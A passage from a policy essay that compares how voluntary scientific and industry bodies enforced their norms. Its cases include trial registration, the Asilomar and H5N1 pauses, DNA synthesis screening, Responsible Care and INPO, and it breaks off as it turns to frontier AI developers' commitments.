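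If disorganisation is the main cause, sponsors may need evidence that someone is monitoring them more than they need a large fine. UAEM found that the FDA's notices usually got sponsors to comply. UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* also reports that average compliance rose among 39 sponsors after the group confronted them with data from a public tracker, though UAEM was assessing its own campaign. The NIH can go further and withhold grants, a threat that helped to change genome laboratories' behaviour in the 1990s. But government auditors concluded in 2022 that the NIH had not made sure the trials it funded met the reporting rules. The NIH has since sent more than 300 letters about possible breaches.

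### Why the editors did as well as Congress

Four years after the editors' deadline for registration, 28% of trials in leading journals were still unregistered. The FDA estimates that 29.6% of trials had no posted results nineteen years after Congress passed its law. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the law, because posting results takes much more work than registering and can be embarrassing. The law probably had some effect, since sponsors posted results in a registry for only 15% of the 200 global-health trials, many of which US law would not have covered. Even so, editors with no legal powers achieved about the same level of compliance as a statute with multimillion-dollar penalties, and did so much faster.

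An editor can enforce a registration rule simply by declining a paper, which leaves the author to fix the problem or submit elsewhere. A trial sponsor, by contrast, loses nothing unless the FDA acts. Before deciding to seek a fine, the FDA has to determine whether the law covers the trial, send a preliminary notice, review the case, send a formal notice and wait 30 days.

But journals could enforce only what they checked. Editors could easily see whether a paper had a PDB code, a repository number or a registration number, and most authors learned to supply one. Checking whether the microarray files were usable or the registered outcome matched the published one took more work, and editors often didn't do it. The PDB was more successful because it required experimental data with each submission and had software to check the model. A trial registry could likewise reject a form with a blank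 primary outcome, but someone would still have to read the entry to tell whether it was meaningful.

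## Have scientists and companies restrained dangerous work by agreement?

Some scientific agreements have set restraint norms, which ask researchers not to do certain work or companies not to sell certain products. These norms are meant to act earlier than journals, which can refuse to publish an experiment only after someone has done it. The Bermuda Principles and similar agreements set sharing norms, which ask people to hand over something they have already made.

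Breaches of a restraint norm are usually harder to detect than breaches of a data-sharing norm. Anyone can search a public database and notice that a laboratory's sequences are missing, but a laboratory can run a forbidden experiment in secret. Restraint also tends to require a bigger sacrifice. A genome centre that released its data every night lost a head start, whereas a virologist who observes a pause gives up the result, and an AI developer that delays a model gives up sales.

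A single defector also does more damage under a pause than under a data-sharing agreement. If one of twenty laboratories keeps its data secret, the public still gets the data from the other nineteen, but a dangerous virus exists once any one of them makes it. The one advantage of a pause is that any laboratory can comply with it, whereas some genome centres lacked the equipment to release data daily.

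### The recombinant DNA pause

In 1972 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and his colleagues proposed joining DNA from a monkey virus to a virus that infects *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that bacteria carrying such recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different sources) could escape and infect people. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed how to put recombinant DNA into bacteria and copy it there, which made the technique available to many more laboratories. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) recounts how scientists at a conference that June asked the US National Academy of Sciences for guidelines, and the academy set up a committee under Berg.

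In a letter published in *Science* on 26 July 1974, the committee asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as those that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, until they understood the hazards better. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the pause was "universally observed". Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so this means only that no breach came to light. But a scientist had little to gain from a secret experiment, since publishing it would have revealed the breach. The pause was also narrow enough that researchers could carry on with other recombinant DNA work.

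The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met for four days at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end it. A few lawyers and 16 journalists also attended. The scientists agreed, though not unanimously, that the work should resume under strict rules.

The rules matched precautions to the estimated risk. Physical containment kept organisms inside the laboratory, with measures ranging from ordinary good practice to sealed rooms with filtered air. Biological containment meant using weakened bacteria that would probably die if they got out. Riskier experiments needed more of both, and the most dangerous ones stayed off limits.

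The NIH turned this scheme into guidelines on 23 June 1976, with four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. Scientists could sometimes use weaker containment of one kind if they used stronger containment of the other. For experiments on random pieces of monkey or human DNA, for example, they could use either the most secure type of laboratory, or the next most secure type with a bacterium that further tests had confirmed was weak. Universities set up local committees to oversee the work, and the NIH could withhold grants from scientists who broke the rules. Scientists had drafted the norm and a funder enforced it, as also happened at Bermuda twenty years later.

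The system did not prevent every breach. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, which was racing to clone the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the clones and repeated the work with a certified carrier, but most people learned of this only months later, from a report in *Science*.

### Companies outside the NIH's reach

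The guidelines did not bind companies that took no NIH money. Other federal agencies adopted them for their own research, and members of Congress proposed extending them to industry, but no such bill became law. Many companies voluntarily submitted details of their recombinant DNA work to the NIH for approval.

Companies had good reasons to follow the NIH's rules. Some states and cities were already regulating the research, and a company that ignored the NIH would have strengthened the case for a federal law. Companies that hoped to sell drugs made by engineered bacteria would also later need the government's approval. However, the evidence is skewed toward compliance, because only the companies that applied to the NIH left a record. The Asilomar rules were also a poor fit for industry. OODA Loop's *Beneath the Biotech Boom* points out that their drafters had academic research in mind, and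 that standards for biotechnology products came later.

### Who decided what counted as a risk

Critics of Asilomar mostly accept that scientists kept to the rules, but object to who wrote them. Almost everyone with a say at the meeting was a scientist, and many of them wanted to use the technique. They treated the risk as a laboratory safety problem, which they knew how to manage, and left aside biological weapons, the ethics of altering human genes, and who would own and profit from the results. Cohen and Boyer had signed the 1974 letter, and Stanford applied for a patent on their method that November.

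Blue and Hogan draw on Ben Hurlbut, a historian of science who argues that the Asilomar model "gets democracy wrong". In his view, the public should help decide what a technology is for, not just hear from experts that it is safe. Blue and Hogan add that the model caused problems for scientists in the 1990s, when assurances about containment did little to calm the controversy over genetically modified food because many of the objections were about commerce and ethics.

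Berg defended the narrow agenda because he thought the meeting succeeded by sticking to plausible risks that technical experts could do something about. In *Self-Regulation of Science*, Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016) argue from the early history of the NIH guidelines that self-regulation is feasible, though they concede that more recent events, including accidents at federal laboratories, seem to show otherwise. The guidelines were also easier to change than a statute. The NIH began relaxing them within a few years, as experience suggested that most of the feared hazards were small.

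Berg was probably right that a broader agenda would have made agreement in four days impossible, but that doesn't justify leaving the public out afterwards. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of ordinary residents to study them. After several months the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards. Lay people could evidently follow the issues, and involving them only delayed the work.

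Many of Asilomar's original organisers attended a workshop 25 years later, where participants agreed that the Asilomar model was no longer appropriate. One reason was that commercial interests in genetics had grown so strong that people would no longer trust scientists to govern themselves.

### The bird-flu pause

H5N1 bird flu has killed around half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. They wanted to learn whether the virus could start a pandemic and which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics feared an accident, or that someone would copy the work. That December, a US advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the papers without the details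 needed to repeat the experiments.

On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would stop such work for 60 days to give governments and scientists time to discuss it. That proved too short to settle much, and a World Health Organization meeting in February recommended an extension. The pause lasted just over a year. The advisory board changed its position in March after seeing revised manuscripts, and both papers appeared in full by the end of June. The pause delayed new experiments but did not prevent the existing results from being published.

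The researchers ended the pause on 23 January 2013. They argued that the work was important for public health and that the pause had served its purpose, because the World Health Organization had issued safety guidance and several governments had decided how to oversee the research. They said that laboratories in countries that had not yet decided, and anyone with American funding, should keep waiting. No breach of the pause came to light. But the people who wanted to do the experiments had set its length and judged when its aims had been met, and no outside body had to agree.

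The US government then took over, and in February 2013 it introduced a special review for proposals to fund such H5N1 experiments. In October 2014, after the accidents at federal laboratories, it stopped new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and the concern here was experiments that might make a virus deadlier or more contagious. The halt lasted until December 2017, when a new review process for funding replaced it.

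President Trump ordered another halt to funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in May 2025, and a new policy on high-risk biology followed in July 2026. In Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya says the policy recognises some research as "too risky to pursue" and holds researchers, institutions and funders accountable for reporting risks. The scientists' pause gave time for a debate, but the longer restrictions came from the government, which funded much of the research.

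### Companies that check DNA orders

Biologists now order much of their DNA from companies that make it chemically. Almost all orders are harmless, but a customer could order part of a dangerous virus. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* had a small fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London, and the companies saw that such stories could badly hurt the industry.

Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, describe several attempts to set a common screening rule. Seven companies formed a consortium in 2006, partly to prevent badly designed laws, but it relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive. In 2009 a second group, founded by German firms, was finishing a code that required human experts to examine suspicious orders. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a faster and cheaper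 check that used only software.

Critics objected that the cheaper method was less effective than what many firms already did, and its backers withdrew it by September. Otherwise, a price war over safety might well have followed. In November, GeneArt and DNA2.0 joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose protocol required expert review after all. The companies knew that officials were paying attention because the US government was about to publish its own draft guidance, which appeared eight days later.

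Under the protocol, members use software to compare each order with databases of known sequences, including one of regulated pathogens. If the software flags an order, an expert decides whether to accept it, investigate the customer or refuse. Members also check who their customers are, keep records for eight years and report suspicious orders. They promise to supply DNA from regulated pathogens only to genuine laboratories doing legitimate research. The latest version, 3.0, dates from September 2024 and brought the protocol closer to new US government policy.

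To join the consortium, a DNA synthesis company must show that it can screen orders. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) counted 23 members and reported that the consortium does not require another test after a company joins. Independent testing has since found gaps in companies' screening, including at some members, although the consortium called one prominent test misleading.

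The consortium's reach depends on whether one counts output or companies. In 2009 the trade magazine GEN reported that the five founders made 80% of all synthesised genes, and Technology Networks' *IDT Presents at Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues* later put the consortium's share at about 80% of world capacity. These look like the industry's own estimates, and they cover genes but not the shorter pieces of DNA that many more companies sell. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 69 of more than 700 known providers worldwide, or about 10%, had screening that an outsider could identify. Both figures could be right, because a few large companies do most of the business, but the smaller companies still matter because someone who wants dangerous DNA needs only one willing seller.

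### The price of checking

Software can screen a DNA order cheaply, and some good tools are free. Expert review of flagged orders costs more, and its share of the price has grown because DNA has become much cheaper. If a review costs a company $80, that is 8% of a $1,000 order but 40% once the same DNA sells for $200. A company that doesn't screen can charge less and ship sooner, and Zakaria and colleagues point out that the least careful companies determine how much protection everyone gets.

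The disadvantage to companies that screen is real but may be modest. Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, a report that argues for compulsory screening, found that screening makes up a relatively small part of operating costs for companies that make long or difficult DNA sequences. Nearly all the manufacturers and customers they interviewed said the biggest cost was not knowing what "good enough" screening looks like, so a company can't tell whether it is spending more than its rivals. They also report expert estimates that 20% of synthetic DNA orders still go unscreened.

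Large manufacturers have responded by asking for a law, which would make their competitors bear the same costs. In June 2026 some of them signed an open letter calling for compulsory screening, alongside the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, support such rules but warn that the rules could entrench large companies, which can comply more easily. Free screening tools reduce that danger, though small companies would still have to pay for experts.

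### From guidance to rules

The US government issued voluntary guidance on screening in 2010, and a 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute found that companies widely followed it. In 2024 the White House required federally funded researchers, from 26 April 2025, to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that declared they met its screening framework. On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They missed the deadline by 15 months, and Epstein and colleagues found that researchers were unsure which rules applied in the meantime.

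The replacement, issued on 5 November 2026, requires federally funded researchers to buy from certified suppliers, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, will write the standards and test both the screening software and the suppliers, so a company's own assurance will no longer be enough. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

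It still leaves out customers who don't use federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A supplier that serves only these customers can therefore keep avoiding the cost of the checks by not doing them. Bills in both houses of Congress would cover the whole US market.

Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a binding law, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. China has no national rule, but some of its largest manufacturers, including BGI, have joined the consortium. Foreign companies that sell to American customers with federal grants have a commercial reason to screen even where no law requires it.

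### Why the pauses held and screening leaked

| | Recombinant DNA | Bird flu | Gene synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Laboratories in a new field, with about 150 scientists at Asilomar | 39 researchers | 5 companies at first and 23 by 2022, out of more than 700 worldwide |
| Length of restraint | About 7 months, then graded rules | 60 days planned, just over a year in practice | Since 2009, with no end date |
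| How a breach would come to light | Publication, or a colleague talking | Publication, or a colleague talking | Test orders, or an investigation after harm |
| Who could gain by defecting | Laboratories racing for a discovery, and later companies | Laboratories racing to publish | Any company that skips the checks |

Both pauses involved few people, most of whom knew one another's work, and asked them to delay work rather than abandon it. Scientists who broke a pause would have had to publish to get credit, which would have exposed them. The scientists also depended on funders who were watching. These conditions made compliance fairly easy, so the two pauses are weak evidence that scientists would give up valuable work permanently.

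A DNA company that skips its checks earns money on each sale without publishing anything. The customer may never find out, and no one else will unless someone places a test order or a crime leads investigators to the seller. Even so, the consortium has lasted 17 years, much longer than either pause. Its members have to refuse very few orders, and they all stand to lose if DNA sold by one of them causes an outbreak. But companies outside the consortium face the same risk to the industry's reputation, and many of them apparently still don't screen.

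Restraint is hardest when one person can break an agreement using ordinary equipment. In 2015 Berg helped organise a meeting in California where scientists, ethicists and lawyers discussed editing the genes of human embryos. They strongly discouraged anyone from using the technique to make babies. Three years later He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans, but none had publicly warned about them. Researchers around the world condemned the experiment, but his punishment came from a Chinese court, which sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

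## Which conditions made a voluntary body effective?

The Human Genome Project had dominant funders, a rule that outsiders could check and a product that every member wanted, so we can't tell from its history alone which of these made laboratories comply. The other scientific agreements differed from one another in several ways at once, which also makes it hard to isolate any one condition. Research on cooperation helps to separate the conditions, as do two industrial safety programmes, one in nuclear power and one in chemicals, which began ten years apart and had very different results.

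### How people govern a shared resource

Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, and her colleagues collected case studies of fisheries, forests, irrigation systems and other resources that many people use and any of them can overuse. They found many communities that had looked after such a commons for a long time by making and enforcing their own rules. Until the 1980s, many scholars had assumed that users would ruin a commons unless a government or a private owner took control.

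In *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, Ostrom says she first tried to find the specific rules behind these successes, but gave up because the rules varied too much from place to place. The cases included 27 kinds of rule just for who could use the resource. She then looked for broader features that the long-lasting systems shared and the failed ones lacked, and called them design principles.

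The principles most relevant to a voluntary body are clear membership, monitoring and graduated sanctions. Everyone knows who may use the resource. Users, or people accountable to them, check how much each person takes. Penalties start very low and grow if someone keeps breaking the rules, so a fisherman who overfishes might get a warning the first time and lose a week's fishing the third. Other principles include sharing costs in proportion to benefits, letting users help change the rules, and settling disputes quickly and cheaply.

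*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) tested the principles against 77 later cases. The table gives the share of communities that succeeded with and without each feature. The totals vary because many case studies did not mention every feature.

| Feature | Succeeded with it | Succeeded without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear membership | 31 of 39 (79%) | 2 of 24 (8%) |
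| Active monitoring | 32 of 42 (76%) | 3 of 21 (14%) |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 (96%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Costs in proportion to benefits | 11 of 12 (92%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 (65%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |

These are correlations, and the cause may sometimes run the other way. Agrawal and Chhatre, whom Cox and colleagues cite, found that Indian villages with forest guards had forests in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards once a forest was in trouble. Some critics argue that a community with strong ties doesn't need sanctions, and describe villages in Zimbabwe that preferred to negotiate a consensus.

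Ostrom's group also ran experiments in which eight people repeatedly chose how many tokens to invest in a shared resource. The group would earn the most by investing 36 tokens in total, but standard game theory predicted that self-interest would push the total to 64. When participants couldn't talk, they invested even more. When they could talk face to face, they did much better, although nothing held them to their promises. When they could instead pay to fine one another, they did so so often that the cost used up much of the gain. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of sanctions did best, earning 90% of the maximum.

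In a related experiment in Colombia, the experimenters imposed a rule on some villagers, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection each round. These villagers took more from the resource than villagers who had no rule but could talk to each other. A poorly enforced rule from outside can evidently limit use less than communication does, at least among people who know one another.

### What members get that outsiders don't

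Economists use the term "club good" for a benefit that many people can enjoy at once but that the provider can keep from outsiders, such as a golf course. Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Green Clubs*, apply the idea to voluntary environmental programmes. Members accept the cost of behaving better than the law requires, and in return they can use the programme's good name. Membership is supposed to show customers and investors which companies are careful, since they may be willing to reward those companies but can't easily identify them.

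A voluntary body has to offer members a benefit that non-members don't get, because a company can enjoy cleaner air or a better reputation for its industry without joining. Nash, writing on trade associations' environmental codes, makes the same point about lobbying, which also helps non-members. She found that associations impose codes mainly in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

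Strict rules make a programme's name more valuable, but fewer companies will join. A larger membership makes the name better known, but if every company belongs, the name no longer distinguishes the good ones. Some programmes address this with several levels. LEED, which certifies buildings, has ordinary, silver, gold and platinum ratings. Valuable rewards don't guarantee a large membership. Nash found in *Government Clubs* that the government programmes offering the most relief from regulation tended to have the fewest members, and traced this to their design. Presumably agencies ask more of companies in return for greater relief.

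Potoski and Prakash identify another problem of trust. Once a programme has a good reputation, its organisers could quietly relax the rules, which would cheat the public. They could also tighten the rules after members have invested in new equipment and would find it expensive to leave. Companies and the public therefore need to know who can change the rules, and how.

### When a member complies

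These ideas fit into a simple model. A member complies when:

C < p × S + V

C is the cost of complying, p is the chance that someone detects a breach, S is the cost of the sanction to the member, and V is the value of the benefits that only complying members get. Benefits that members get even if they cheat may persuade a company to join but give it no reason to comply.

Suppose five manufacturers form an association whose members must each run safety tests costing $10 million a year. They pool the results, and a company that has run the tests itself can use the others' results to improve its plants, which is worth $7 million a year. Membership also brings each company $5 million worth of good publicity, whether or not it runs the tests. The association catches half of the members that skip the tests and fines each one it catches $12 million.

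C is 10, which is less than p × S + V (6 + 7 = 13), so members comply. The first row of the table shows what a company gains or loses under each choice, in millions of dollars a year. Each of the other rows differs from the first in one way.

| Situation | Join and test | Join and skip the tests | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good checking, no hold-out | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Chance of detection falls to 10% | 2 | 3.8 | 0 |
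| A hold-out takes $4 million of sales from each company that tests | −2 | −1 | 0 |

Weak checking makes it profitable to join and cheat. To restore compliance, the association would have to raise the fine above $30 million, which few voluntary bodies could collect. The hold-out sells more cheaply because it runs no tests, which raises members' cost of complying to $14 million, so they do best to leave. A law requiring the hold-out to test its products would remove this reason to leave without changing the association.

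Cheating can also spread. If two of the other four members stop testing, the pooled results might be worth only $3.5 million to a company that still tests. Then p × S + V falls to $9.5 million, below the $10 million cost, and the remaining members have a reason to stop too.

The model assumes that members decide whether to comply by calculating their own interest. Ostrom's experiments suggest that people who can talk to one another cooperate more than this predicts. Potoski and Prakash add that some companies, especially small ones, break rules because they lack the staff or knowledge to follow them. Raising S may do little to make these companies comply, as with the disorganised sponsors of clinical trials.

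### Responsible Care, a code without penalties

In the 1980s Americans lost confidence in the chemical industry, particularly after an accident at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The public blamed the whole industry, so no company could repair its reputation alone. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. It had ten guiding principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices.

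The codes listed what companies had to manage but didn't specify the results they had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme but had not done so when King and Lenox examined the programme's effect in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

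King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because US law required plants to report their toxic emissions. They used data for 1987–1996 from 3,606 chemical plants, which belonged to about 1,500 companies. About 130 of the companies took part in the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. The participants were mostly large and owned around a third of the plants.

King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, because simply adding up pounds would have treated a mild solvent like a poison. A pound of arsenic counted the same as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each year and each branch of the industry, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit, and measured how far each plant was above or below that level.

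Well-known companies were more likely to be members, as were those that polluted more than others in their branch of the industry. Members did not improve faster than non-members. In some analyses they improved more slowly, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members began improving faster than before, while members continued at about their earlier pace.

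There are other possible explanations. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. The programme may also have drawn attention to companies outside it and pushed them to improve, a benefit that wouldn't show up in a comparison of the two groups. The codes also covered more than pollution. Estimates for 1988–2001 suggest that membership reduced accidents, with the size of the reduction ranging from 0.7 to 3 a year per 100 plants.

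The result on pollution, though, fits the model. Nobody outside a company checked its progress, the association punished no one, and a company benefited from the programme's reputation whether or not it cut emissions. King and Lenox also point to a difference from Ostrom's cases. Overfishing leaves neighbouring fishermen with fewer fish to catch, but a competitor's pollution hurts a chemical company mainly if the public finds out. Members can therefore protect themselves by improving the industry's image without reducing pollution.

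The association later added outside checks. By 2002 it had replaced the codes with a new management system and introduced a security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, every member had to be certified by a third party.

Certification seems to have made little difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants, 821 in all, between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Both analyses could have missed a small effect. The value of independent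 checking depends on the rule being checked. An auditor who certifies a management system mostly confirms that a company has procedures, and the company can follow those without polluting less.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The companies that ran America's other reactors realised that one operator's mistake could threaten them all. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year, before the president's commission on the accident published its final report, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*.

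INPO inspects each plant with teams that include experienced staff from other companies. The industry helps write the standards, but INPO has the final decision. It gives each plant a numerical grade and keeps the report confidential. The company's chief executive hears the findings in person, which *Nuclear the example for safety culture* (World Nuclear News) describes as sometimes painful. If a plant doesn't improve, INPO can take the matter to the company's board. Slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, list changes of leadership among the possible consequences. These are graduated sanctions of the kind Ostrom described.

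INPO had less authority at first. According to the CSIS slides, some members challenged it during its first five years, and after a review by senior executives it had more power to hold companies to account.

Membership in the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is legally voluntary, but an operator could hardly do without it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* counted 27 members. The grade INPO gives a plant affects what the plant pays the industry's collective insurance company. Devanney, who thinks INPO is far more effective than the government regulator, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance. He also argues that the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear liability, made the plants insurers of one another, so each has a financial interest in how safely the others operate.

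The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), can close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. A company that ignored a bad private grade from INPO therefore risked a public and much more expensive penalty. King and Lenox add that regulation limited competition between power companies, so a company that spent more on safety was less likely to lose customers to one that spent less.

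In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded several companies to shut plants or delay opening them until they had fixed particular safety problems. It is much harder to say how far INPO made the industry safer overall. *US / Nuclear Industry Performance At Highest Levels Ever, Says NEI* (Dalton, 2020) reports an industry group's claim of record safety and performance, but the group credited the NRC and the companies' own safety culture as well as INPO. Because every operator belongs to INPO, nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did for chemicals. The inspection reports are confidential, and many of the favourable accounts come from the industry or from people who have worked for INPO, such as its former head James Ellis. Ellis lists confidentiality among the reasons INPO works, since plants have less to fear from being candid, but it also keeps outsiders from checking whether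 INPO's grades are fair.

The two programmes appear to support opposite advice about who should handle monitoring and enforcement. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information*, a summary of Ostrom's work, concludes that both work better when insiders do them. King and Lenox recommend "informed outsiders", because a trade association may go easy on its members or use penalties strategically.

Differences in what insiders stand to lose probably explain much of the conflict. Users of a fishery want to catch cheats because they lose fish to them, and nuclear operators want to find a badly run plant because an accident there could close their own. Chemical companies had less to gain from exposing a polluter, so they needed someone else to do it. INPO used insiders to inspect the plants and relied on a regulator to deal with companies that ignored the inspectors.

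The presidential commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered recommending a similar body for oil drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said any such body would have to supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010).

### Comparing the bodies

The model suggests what to look for in the other cases. A shared funder or a gatekeeper can impose a severe sanction, and a checkable rule makes violations easier to detect. A shared benefit gives members a reason to take part, while hold-outs can make compliance more expensive. Legal backing can increase the sanction for members and extend it to companies that never joined. The scores below are judgements, and some are debatable.

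| Body or agreement | Paymaster or gatekeeper | Checkable rule | Shared benefit | Few hold-outs | Legal backstop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bermuda Principles | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Early release, though seldom daily |
| Fort Lauderdale agreement (data users) | No | No | Yes | No | No | Some users ignored it |
| SNP Consortium | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Easily beat its target |
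| GA4GH | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | Wide use of some technical standards |
| GISAID | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Millions of genomes, disputed enforcement |
| Protein Data Bank | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Deposit became routine |
| MIAME | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Much of the data missing or unusable |
| Journal editors' trial registration rule | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Many more registrations, often poor ones |
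| Recombinant DNA and bird-flu pauses | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No known breach |
| International Gene Synthesis Consortium | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Members screen, many other companies don't |
| Responsible Care | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | No faster cut in pollution |
| INPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Plants closed or delayed, overall effect uncertain |

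A checkable rule comes closest to being necessary. The Bermuda Principles, the SNP Consortium, the Protein Data Bank and INPO all had one. Journals backed MIAME, but it had no checkable rule and did badly. The research pauses are at best a doubtful exception, because nobody can be sure that every laboratory complied.

In the same four bodies, someone also controlled something members needed, such as grants, contracts, publication or insurance. Such control may not be necessary everywhere, since many of Ostrom's communities enforced their rules themselves. Their members were typically neighbours who depended on the same water or fish, which made it hard to leave. Companies with other customers and sources of money can leave more easily, so a voluntary body for them probably needs a gatekeeper or a regulator. The law keeps members in FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory organisation.

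Members also need to gain something, but the benefit doesn't always have to be exclusive, as the SNP Consortium's free map showed. King and Lenox cite the economist Mancur Olson's argument that in a small group, a few members may value a shared benefit enough to pay for it even if others get it free. The consortium's ten drug companies fit that description. In a group of a thousand with a vaguer benefit, such as a better reputation for the industry, most members would be tempted to let others pay.

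A voluntary body works better when there are few hold-outs, but how much this matters depends on how much they can harm members. Hold-outs did little harm to the SNP Consortium, but they can undercut DNA synthesis companies that screen orders.

The genome laboratories and the crystallographers did not need a legal backstop, and the patchy reporting of clinical-trial results shows that having one isn't enough. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* nevertheless concludes that effective industry programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, along with impartial checking and a forum for changing the rules. Industry may depend more on the law because companies have no equivalent of the scientists' funders and journals.

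The conditions also depend on one another. In the model, the chance of detection multiplies the sanction, so a large fine has no effect if violations are never detected. Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, found something similar when they re-examined 69 of the cases that Cox and colleagues had used. Successful communities averaged 8.7 of 11 features based on Ostrom's principles, and unsuccessful ones averaged 4.3. Every community with ten or eleven features succeeded, but the presence of any single feature did little to predict success. The combination that mattered also varied with the resource. Clear membership was important for mobile resources such as tuna, while monitoring mattered more for forests and irrigation.

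### What the survivors leave out

Twelve cases are too few to separate conditions that so often occur together, and most of these bodies are well known because they achieved something. Cox and colleagues' figures show how misleading it can be to look only at successes. The government respected the community's right to make its own rules in 28 of 31 successful communities (90%), but also in 13 of 20 failed ones (65%). Monitors were users or answered to them in 27 of 29 successful communities (93%), but in only one of nine failed ones (11%). Someone who studied only the successful communities would think the two features equally important.

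Even these figures need some caution, because researchers had to judge from other people's descriptions whether each feature was present. Baggio and colleagues disagreed with some of the earlier judgements, and only 27 of their 69 cases had complete information.

In studies of industry, too, failures are harder to find than successes. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw their lessons from aviation and nuclear power, where they consider consortia to have been key to improving safety. King and Lenox found that Responsible Care's members were not cutting pollution faster than non-members. They could show this only because the law made every large plant report its emissions, and they thought such an investigation would be almost impossible in many other industries.

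## What have frontier AI developers agreed, and have they kept to it?

In July 2023 seven AI companies made promises to the White House, and four of them founded the Frontier Model Forum. Developers have since made further promises, exchanged warnings about flaws in their models and let government scientists test models before release. Nobody behind these arrangements has the power over developers that the NIH and the Wellcome Trust had over genome laboratories. Whether the arrangements worked depends on whether one judges them by what developers told one another, by what developers published, or by whether the arrangements changed a decision about releasing a model.

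### The Frontier Model Forum

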